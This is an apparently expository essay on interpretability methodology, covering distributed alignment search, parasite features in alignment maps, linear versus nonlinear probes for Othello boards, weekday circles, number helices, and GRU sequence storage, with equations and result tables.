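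Yoo does not report the error of the identity map, which is the obvious baseline. In a layer that adds a vector a tenth as long as the next activation, a fitted map with an error of 0.41 would predict that activation less accurately than the unchanged input $h$ would. Fitting the local maps to $h' - h$ and adding $h$ back would remove this problem, because a layer that copies its input would leave nothing to fit.

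### Why the remainder points elsewhere

The weak alignment between the remainder and the fitted step is partly a property of least squares. When there are enough examples to determine an unrestricted linear map, the best fit satisfies $\sum_i r_i h_i^\top = 0$ on the data used for fitting. It follows that

$$\sum_i r_i^\top \big(T(h_i) - h_i\big) = 0 .$$

In total, the remainder is perpendicular to the fitted step, whatever the layer computes. The full step is the sum of the two, $\Delta_{\text{full}} = \Delta_{\text{tok}} + r$. If $r$ is perpendicular to $\Delta_{\text{tok}}$ and a third as long, the cosine between the full and fitted steps is 0.95. Any reasonably good regression would show the same contrast, even if its remainder were pure noise.

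The equation does not apply exactly to Yoo's local linear fits, because the tested token is not one of the examples. But unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.02, so a remainder 60 degrees from the fitted step is closely aligned with it by comparison. Fitting errors can cause such alignment, because an error in $T(h)$ enters $\Delta_{\text{tok}}$ with a plus sign and $r$ with a minus sign, which pushes them in opposite directions. The main results use absolute cosines, so they don't distinguish this from alignment in the same direction.

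The reported sizes and angles are also difficult to combine. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the full and fitted steps, and $\varphi$ the angle between the remainder and the fitted step. The parts of $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ and $r$ perpendicular to $\Delta_{\text{tok}}$ are identical, so

$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{full}}\rVert \sin\theta = \lVert r\rVert \sin\varphi .$$

If $\theta$ has a cosine of 0.99, $\varphi$ is between 60 and 90 degrees, and the remainder is 0.41 times as long as the next activation, the layer's step would have to be 2.5 to 2.9 times as long as that activation. This could happen where a layer cancels a very large coordinate, but it is unlikely at a typical token. The angles and the errors more probably come from different layers or models.

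Very large coordinates can make a fit look better than it is. If two vectors with 1,000 coordinates share a single value of 300 and have unrelated values of +1 or −1 everywhere else, their cosine is about 0.99. Real models come close to this. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia-12B introduces two coordinates that dominate the covariance of the activations. Salfati reports that in GPT-2, two directions out of 768 hold 90% of the variance after block 3.

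The small coordinates still matter to the model. When Salfati kept only the eight directions with the most variance in GPT-2's middle blocks, about 95% of the variance remained, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Relative error has the same weakness as cosine, since getting the largest coordinates right is enough to make it small. The projection onto leading directions has it too, because the leading direction tends to lie along a dominant coordinate. Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, or leaving out the largest few, would show how much of the geometry depends on the largest coordinates.

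### Context already present in the token

The tokenwise part can include contributions from attention as well as the MLPs, so the split between the tokenwise part and the remainder doesn't match the split between MLPs and attention. After the first attention layer, a token's activation already contains information about earlier tokens. In "New York", for example, the activation at "York" soon contains information about "New". If a later attention layer adds something that depends on "New", a map given only the activation at "York" can often predict it. As explained earlier, if the tokenwise class is sufficiently rich, the remainder contains only what the token's own activation cannot predict.

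*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) uses this predictability to save computing time, replacing selected attention layers with linear maps of the layers' inputs. Where such a replacement works, a linear map can reproduce most of what the attention layer contributed.

Choosing nearest neighbours makes absorption more likely, because the closest activations to "York" in "New York" will often be other occurrences of "York" after "New". Attention adds a similar vector to each of them, and the local fit treats this shared part as tokenwise. The remainder can therefore be small even when attention contributes a lot.

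Yoo writes that the remainder may come from interaction between tokens, nonlinear effects outside the class, or other structured computation, and that it does not isolate a single mechanism. What counts as interaction depends on the chosen class. The Mamba results support Yoo's caution, because two models without attention show a similar decomposition.

A remainder may still contain simple structure, as research on sparse autoencoders shows. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted linear maps from activations to the autoencoders' errors. These maps predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Similarly, fitting a second map to Yoo's remainders, with all tokens pooled, would reveal any part that a single linear map could have predicted.

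### Larger errors and larger changes in output

The correlation between error and output change has an ordinary explanation as well. For a small error $\delta$ in an activation, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $p$ holds the model's next-token probabilities and $J$ is the derivative of the model's scores, before the softmax, with respect to the activation. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the divergence. For errors of length $s$ in random directions, the average is $s^2 \operatorname{tr}(F)/2d$. If $F$ does not vary too much between tokens, ranking them by error should roughly rank them by output change, even if the errors are meaningless.

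The averages for linear maps fit this rule well. The relative error grows from 0.18 in the low group to 0.62 in the high group, which under the rule would multiply the divergence by $(0.62/0.18)^2$, or about 12. The reported divergence grows by about the same factor, from 0.00061 to 0.00750. The large linear remainders therefore affect the output no more than the small ones, relative to their squared length.

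The rule is not inevitable, however. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to the MLP outputs of language models and found only a weak correlation between a vector's length and the change in the model's loss. The effect could vary as much as a thousandfold with the vector's direction. They measured the loss on the actual next token, which can rise or fall, whereas KL divergence is never negative and accounts for all possible next tokens. Even so, their result makes it less likely that a correlation of 0.9 is automatic.

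Comparing the effect of each remainder with that of a random vector of the same length would separate the role of direction from that of size. Yoo reports no such control, but Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, ran one on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2. Measured by KL divergence, replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance. This seemed to show that the errors lay in especially important directions.

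In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then changed the random baseline to account for activations varying much more along some directions than others. They drew random activations with the same covariance as real ones and used the difference between two draws as the direction. With this baseline, the autoencoder errors no longer looked unusually harmful, although the comparison varied by layer. They also found that directions which subtract the original activation have a larger effect than otherwise similar directions. This matters for Yoo's low-rank maps because a fit to 64 neighbours discards the part of the activation outside their span, so a fair control would have to discard just as much.

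The comparison between linear maps and MLPs gives some evidence that direction matters. Overall, the MLPs have slightly larger errors (0.43 against 0.41) but change the output only about half as much. Both changes are small. A divergence of 0.0036 is equivalent to a model moving from even odds between two tokens to about 54% and 46%. The size of the errors cannot explain the difference, so the MLPs' errors must lie more in directions to which the later layers respond weakly, or fall on less sensitive tokens. Giving one token's remainder to another, rescaled to the same relative length, would help decide between these explanations.

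## Matching activations to the variables of an algorithm

A map from one layer to the next can fit well without revealing which algorithm the network uses. To test a candidate algorithm, researchers use swaps like those described earlier for a network that adds three numbers. The theory behind this test, *causal abstraction*, treats both the algorithm and the network as chains of cause and effect from inputs through intermediate values to an output. Roughly, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two still give the same output whenever a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network are set to the values they have for some other input.

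### Distributed alignment search on one task

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, of four numbers each. It has to decide whether the statements $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ have the same truth value. Sutter and colleagues trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 units, which was right more than 99% of the time, and compared it with three algorithms:

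- *Both equalities* computes $L$, the truth value of $x_1 = x_2$, and $R$, the truth value of $x_3 = x_4$, and then compares them.
- *Left equality* computes only $L$ as a separate variable and does the rest in one step.
- *First argument* copies $x_1$ into a variable and computes the answer from the copy and the other three vectors.

All three give the same answer for every input, so we can't distinguish them by ordinary testing, but we can with swaps. Take a *base* input $(p, p, q, r)$ and a *source* input $(s, s, t, t)$, where different letters stand for different vectors. $L$ is true for both, so copying $L$ from the source to the base leaves the base's answer, "false", unchanged. Copying $x_1$ instead turns the base into $(s, p, q, r)$, where neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "true".

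*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), makes the corresponding swap in the network:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations $h_b$ (base) and $h_s$ (source) at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible alignment map $\phi$ to get $z_b = \phi(h_b)$ and $z_s = \phi(h_s)$. Each variable of the algorithm has its own block of coordinates in $z$, and there is usually a leftover block.
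3. Replace the block for $L$ in $z_b$ with the same block from $z_s$.
4. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to an ordinary activation, put it into the base run, and compute the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

The researcher fixes the block sizes beforehand. Gradient descent then adjusts $\phi$, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answer more probable. For the both-equalities algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained on 1.28 million swaps, of which a third replaced $L$, a third $R$, and a third both. They then measured interchange intervention accuracy on 10,000 new swaps, where guessing would score about 50%.

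*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the leftover block as holding activity that does not affect behaviour. This description does not fit the left-equality algorithm, which has no variable for $R$, so the leftover block must carry whatever information about $x_3$ and $x_4$ the network needs for its output.

Such a search measures error only on the output, so a block can contain more than its label suggests. The original DAS paper found perfect alignments both for equality and for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". But the entailment block, unlike the equality block, could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the individual words.

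### The theorem for unrestricted maps

The theorem mentioned earlier, that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, lets $\phi$ be any invertible function at each layer. Sutter and colleagues proved it for algorithms that solve the task and networks that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Transformers with random weights meet this condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
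- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough for each variable to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, which are the ones DAS uses.

In simplified form, the proof constructs a suitable map by numbering the inputs and letting $\phi$ send the activation of input $k$ to the vector $(k, k, \dots, k)$. Each coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable. Suppose the first coordinate belongs to $L$ and we copy it from input 5 into input 2. The result is $(5, 2, \dots, 2)$. No input's activation maps to this vector, so we are free to choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The vector also identifies both inputs, which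 is enough to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. We can therefore let $\phi^{-1}$ send it to an activation for which the network gives that answer.

The construction always has enough activations to choose from. The third condition guarantees one suitable activation, and because the network is continuous, small changes to that activation do not change the answer. There are therefore uncountably many candidates, and the inputs and swaps use up only countably many of them. Repeating the construction layer by layer handles algorithms with variables at several depths.

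The map in this proof is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network's later layers only turn each chosen activation into an answer, and how the network normally solves the task does not matter. An orthogonal map does not allow activations to be chosen this way, because the activation after the swap is a fixed linear combination of $h_b$ and $h_s$.

The fifth condition is necessary. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answers must already match the algorithm's.

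### Identity, orthogonal and reversible maps

Sutter and colleagues then compared three classes of alignment map in experiments. The identity map leaves the activation as it is, and a greedy search picks which neurons to swap. Orthogonal maps are the class that DAS originally used. The most flexible class consists of reversible residual networks (RevNets), which split a vector into halves $a$ and $b$ and compute

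$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a').$$

$F$ and $G$ can be any small networks. To invert a layer, one computes $b = b' - G(a')$ and then $a = a' - F(b)$. Stacking more layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible.

On the hierarchical equality task, the identity map generally did worst. With orthogonal maps, accuracy for the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, accuracy was close to 100% in every layer. Whether the third layer appeared to store these algorithms' variables therefore depended on the class of map.

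The most flexible RevNets also scored more than 80% on an MLP with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained network does not solve the task. The high score is possible because the score counts only runs with a swap, and after a swap the map itself can supply the answer.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The expressions

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C) \qquad\text{and}\qquad B \wedge (A \vee C)$$

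are logically equivalent but have different intermediate values. Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ each state that two input vectors are equal. Sutter and colleagues trained one MLP to store the two bracketed values of the first expression in fixed sets of neurons in its second layer. With the identity map or an orthogonal map, the first expression matched that layer perfectly, while the second scored about 75%. A network trained to use the second expression gave the reverse result, with about 65% for the wrong algorithm. With RevNets, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks. The restricted maps had identified the right algorithm, and the flexible ones could not.

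RevNets did not fit the first-argument algorithm, however. It scored about 50% with all three classes, although the theorem's construction suggests that a suitable map exists. On the training data, the RevNet reached 99% with 1,000 swaps but could not exceed 55% with 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

The network's third-layer activations help explain why. The closest pairs of inputs with the same $L$ and $R$ were about 45 times closer together there than the closest pairs that differed in $L$ or $R$. The network had nearly erased which vector $x_1$ was, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover it.

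### Language models that cannot do the task

The language models with random weights mentioned earlier had a more realistic task, indirect object identification. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or the second person named is the giver, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

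RevNets achieved the perfect scores on random models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. The researchers suggest that late in training the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

Pythia-410M begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the random starting point. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and orthogonal maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues lean towards reading this pattern as support for linear maps, but they cannot justify the inference formally. Orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

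A failed search does not rule out an alignment. For the random 31M model, the training loss stayed flat until about step 6,000 and then suddenly dropped, so a shorter search would have found no alignment. Among five versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, one learned the task but could not be aligned even with a RevNet, a failure that Sutter and colleagues attribute to the training of the map.

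### The reply from generalisation

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in the proof a form of extreme overfitting. The natural reply is to count an alignment as evidence only if it works on inputs sufficiently different from the training data.

They tested this on Pythia-410M. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they used separate sets of names, the RevNet failed on the randomly initialised model but still scored 100% on the trained one, where the orthogonal map also did reasonably well. The earlier success on random models had apparently depended on names the map had already seen.

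This reply is strong for that task, but testing on new inputs is not always enough. RevNets scored more than 80% on a random MLP in the hierarchical equality task, even though every test input consisted of fresh random vectors. In the experiment with two equivalent expressions, they matched the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on fresh inputs. Testing on new data can expose a memorised lookup table, but a flexible map may also learn a general rule that the network does not use. Researchers faced the same difficulty with flexible probes.

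### Illusions from swapping one direction

The obvious precaution is to allow only linear maps, but these can also mislead. For an orthogonal map that swaps along a single unit vector $v$, the swap formula given earlier becomes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big[v^\top(h_s - h_b)\big]\, v .$$

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every input, although the later layers would change their answer if it moved. Let $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Swapping from the source $(1, 0)$ into the base $(-1, 0)$ gives

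$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate has moved, so the answer changes. The opposite swap moves the coordinate the other way. The property seems to control the answer, even though the network never uses it.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called such cases interpretability illusions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the ensuing dispute in *Parasite Features*. Makelov's group argued that the swaps are unfaithful because they use the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly in the null space, so using it is not wrong in itself.

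A small change to the example supports the reply. Suppose the network stores a variable along $(1,1)$, and the later layers read only the second coordinate. Swapping from $(1,1)$ into $(-1,-1)$ along the same $v$ gives $(1,1)$. The first coordinate is still in the null space, but the swap transfers a variable that the network uses and gives an activation that a real input produces. In the illusion, the swap gave $(0,1)$, which no input produces. The two cases differ in which activations inputs produce, and this can't be determined from $v$ and the later layers alone.

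*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies swaps that create unnatural activations. It distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations, which stay within the null space, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways the network would not otherwise use.

### Parasite features

In English, a subject's gender does not affect whether its verb is singular or plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues nevertheless trained an alignment map to make a language model appear to follow the rule "the man is, the woman are". They call such a spurious variable a *parasite feature*.

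It combines two directions in the activations. The *discriminating direction* $c$ separates the inputs by some property, here the subject's gender. Moving an activation along the *steering direction* $t$ changes some aspect of the output, here the verb's number. A model can have both directions even if it never uses gender to choose a verb's number.

A general linear map can join them more easily than an orthogonal one. Let $\phi(h) = \Phi h$ for an invertible matrix $\Phi$. Swapping the first coordinate of $\phi(h)$ gives

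$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big[r^\top (h_s - h_b)\big]\, w, \qquad r^\top w = 1,$$

where $r$ is the first row of $\Phi$ and $w$ is the first column of $\Phi^{-1}$. The swap reads a difference along $r$ and writes it along $w$. In an orthogonal map, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector. In a general linear map, they can be almost perpendicular. If $c$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit vectors, one can choose

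$$r = c, \qquad w = c + \lambda t .$$

The swap then replaces the base's gender with the source's and also pushes the activation along $t$ by $\lambda$ times the difference in gender.

The factor $\lambda$ must be large enough for a change of gender to change the verb, but small enough for two subjects of the same gender to leave it alone. Let $2\delta$ be the gap between the two groups along $c$, and $\varepsilon$ the spread within each group. Let $m$ be the longest push along $t$ that any input might need to change its verb, and $k$ the push that every input can absorb without changing. A suitable $\lambda$ exists whenever

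$$\frac{m}{2\delta} < \frac{k}{\varepsilon}.$$

Two tight groups with a clear gap between them are therefore enough, even if the gap itself is small.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a linear map matches the network to an algorithm that joins the two directions. The proof also needs an assumption they do not list, that the network gives the algorithm's answers when there is no swap. Pythia-1B doesn't do this for the nonsense rule, because it assigns a higher probability to a singular verb than to a plural one after "the woman". The experiment therefore used a weaker test, which checks whether a swap shifts the verb when the two subjects differ in gender but not when they have the same gender.

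For the experiments, they added very little to a rotation. After rotating the activation, the map applies a 2-by-2 matrix to the first two coordinates and leaves the others alone. The swap replaces only the first coordinate of the result. One matrix of the type they used is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It reads along $(1, 0.9)$ and writes along $(5.3, -4.7)$, 84 degrees away. A difference of 1 along the reading direction produces a change of about 9.5 at right angles to it.

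They trained this map on 400 sentence pairs, at the last token of the subject in Pythia-1B. On 50 held-out pairs, the map gave gender a strong effect on the verb at many layers, a larger effect than a rotation alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the extra matrix and about 8 without it.

### A carry variable in addition

That parasite would mislead no one, because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. A more worrying case involves a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. A person adding 27 and 64 writes 1 in the ones column and carries 1 to the tens column. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) suggested that a language model might also have a variable for the carry. If so, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Searches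 using rotations had not found this variable in Llama-3.1-8B.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace matching the carry variable by adding the 2-by-2 matrix. But when they removed this subspace from the activations at layer 20, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.1% on average. Among pairs of random numbers, 45% require a carry from the ones column, so removing a carry variable that the model needed should have lowered accuracy far more. The evidence isn't conclusive, as they acknowledge, because language models can partly compensate for removed components.

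They also tested whether the subspace was specific to tens. They trained new maps to use the same carry information to change the answer by $n$ instead of 10, for each $n$ from 1 to 9. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible algorithm for addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable. The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

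The clearest diagnostic is a map of the two-dimensional subspace. For each point on a grid, the researchers took a random prompt, moved its activation to that point within the subspace, and recorded how the output changed. In both parasitic cases, the two groups of prompts were clearly separated along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the output did not change. Moving the activation for a sum with a carry to where sums without one normally lie left the answer the same. The answer changed only when the activation moved along the other diagonal, away from both groups.

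For comparison, they trained the same class of map on real subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular prompts lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produced plural verbs. The discriminating and steering directions could point the same way here, so the diagonal pattern in the other cases is not just a by-product of the map.

This check is better at exposing a parasite than at ruling one out. The paper defines the two directions as causally independent in the model, not necessarily perpendicular, and it gives no general test for this independence.

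Testing on new words did not expose parasites either. A map for Llama-3.1-8B made the topic of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" control their sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. In tests using only nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37. A map that joins the two groups of topics to the steering direction generalises because both the groups and the direction also exist for new words.

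### When rotations are enough

Rotations can also create parasites, but the conditions are stricter because a rotation cannot amplify. If $c$ and $t$ are perpendicular, an orthogonal swap can turn at most half of a difference along $c$ into movement along $t$, however many directions it swaps. It reaches this limit when $v$ lies halfway between them:

$$t^\top(h_{\text{new}} - h_b) = \tfrac12\, c^\top(h_s - h_b) + \tfrac12\, t^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

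Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a rotation is sure to work if two conditions hold. The groups must be far enough apart along $c$ for half of the gap to exceed $m$, the longest push needed. Activations within each group must also vary little enough, along both $c$ and $t$, that swaps inside a group don't change the output. (As before, the network must already agree with the algorithm when there is no swap.)

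Suppose the groups lie at about −1 and +1 along $c$, with a spread of 0.1, and $m = 4$ and $k = 1$. A linear map can use any $\lambda$ between 2 and 10. The guarantee for rotations would require the groups to lie beyond −4 and +4.

Some models may meet the stricter conditions. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone made gender control the verb about as well as a rotation with the extra matrix did. At the best layer, the rotation alone multiplied the odds by about 13, and the rotation with the matrix multiplied them by about 12. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that rotations may be finding parasites in this model, or that parasites become more common in larger models, but they leave the question open.

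## Structure that a limited class misses

Parasite features are false positives, because the fitted map finds a variable that the network does not use. A map can also miss a variable that the network encodes. This error is harder to notice, because a failed fit looks much the same whether the structure is absent or the map has the wrong form. The clearest evidence of such misses comes from cases where one fit failed and a different one later succeeded.

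### Black and white on an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. The researchers then tested whether its activations encoded which squares were black, white or empty.

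Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the trained network, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained one. MLP probes brought the error down to 1.7% on the trained network but were still wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained one, so they could not work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the MLP probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

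Judging by their error rate, the linear probes could not read the colour of the discs. After $t$ moves, $4 + t$ squares hold discs, which averages about 53% of the board over a game. A probe that could tell occupied squares from empty ones, but guessed the colours at random, would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. The linear probes did only slightly better than that.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and the linear class but labeled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layer, slightly above the 98.7% of an MLP probe trained on the black and white labels.

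A short formula explains both results. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $p$ be +1 when black is the current player and −1 otherwise, and let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it does not. Then

$$c = p\,m .$$

If the activations store $m$ and $p$ along separate directions, colour is the product of two signs, which an MLP can compute but an affine map cannot. A linear probe was adequate for predicting $m$, and the problem was using colour as the target. Fitting separate linear probes for colour to odd and even moves would also have worked, because $p$ is constant within each group.

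Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these directions. To change a square from the opponent's to the current player's, they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations. The model's predicted legal moves then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding in separately trained models, one of which had a single layer.

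Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In their example, a network computes gravitational force and has a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would fit imperfectly, which might suggest a nonlinear encoding, though squared distance may be the more natural label because Newton's law uses it.

### Features that need several directions

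In a common, narrower form of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that cannot be reduced to single directions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might form a reducible pair. A circle is irreducible because, for any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

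They found such circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In an idealised version, day $k$ sits at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\; \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

A linear probe trained to predict the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.66, even with no noise. It puts Monday at 3 and Sunday at 5, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. A linear probe with two outputs, trained to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle, reaches an $R^2$ of 1 on the same activations. A linear map can therefore read the feature exactly, but it needs two output dimensions. Engels and colleagues make this distinction, and describe their features as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

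To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variance to the circle, moved the activation to another day's point, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation did. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly, and Llama answered 29.

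Numbers need more directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as

$$h_a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\; \cos(2\pi a/T),\; \sin(2\pi a/T)\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top .$$

The first term is a straight line and each pair is a circle, so they form a kind of helix. The pair with $T = 10$ encodes the last digit, and the pair with $T = 2$ encodes whether the number is even. Linear regression finds the matrix $C$.

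To test the fit, they ran GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the fitted activation for the right number and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. For comparison, they inserted the true activation, its nine leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and a polynomial fit with terms from $a$ to $a^9$. They repeated this on other tasks.

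| Task | True activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The polynomial does poorly on addition even though it is nonlinear in $a$ and has as many terms as the helix. A polynomial of degree 9 can change direction at most eight times, so it cannot follow a last digit that runs through its cycle ten times. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have the same effect on the output as one fitted in the correct order, which suggests that the helix class is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. In the last three tasks, the nine components did better than the helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the activations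 may contain structure that the helix misses too.

Sutter and colleagues cite the helix as evidence that networks encode information nonlinearly. That is true if "nonlinear" describes the path that the activations trace as $a$ increases. But a linear map with several outputs can recover the line and the circles, by multiplying an activation by the pseudoinverse of $C$. They also cite the nonlinear syntax probe discussed earlier, whose scores did not require a nonlinear map either.

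### A ring or seven points

Allowing curved features can capture structure that would otherwise be missed, but it can also add structure that the model doesn't use. Any smooth curve through the seven points for the days of the week also passes through the space between them, whether or not the model uses that space. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral 7B does use it. The activation for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and the activation for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday.

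*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model completes with an hour. Moving the activation along the ring, halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model encoded the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the ring.

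Prompts that expressed doubt about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle but left its angle from the nearest day about the same. In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

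An earlier study had moved activations around the ring and found that the output changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues saw this only when they intervened close to the output; at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Part of this pattern arises because the names of the days are separate tokens, but a weaker form remained when they excluded those tokens. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous property such as colour.

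### Sequences stored by size

The circle and the helix both lie in linear subspaces. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case that linear maps with any number of outputs fail to decode. They studied GRUs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in one state vector. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order. Networks with 48 coordinates in the state vector reproduced 95% of sequences without error, those with 64 reproduced 97%, and larger ones reproduced almost all.

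The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. The researchers used a rotation, as in distributed alignment search, to try to swap the token at one position without changing the rest. This worked only in the largest networks. The second hypothesis, that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace, accounted for the mid-sized networks. Both swaps failed almost completely in the smallest networks.

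| State size | Swap one token's subspace | Swap token-pair subspaces | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

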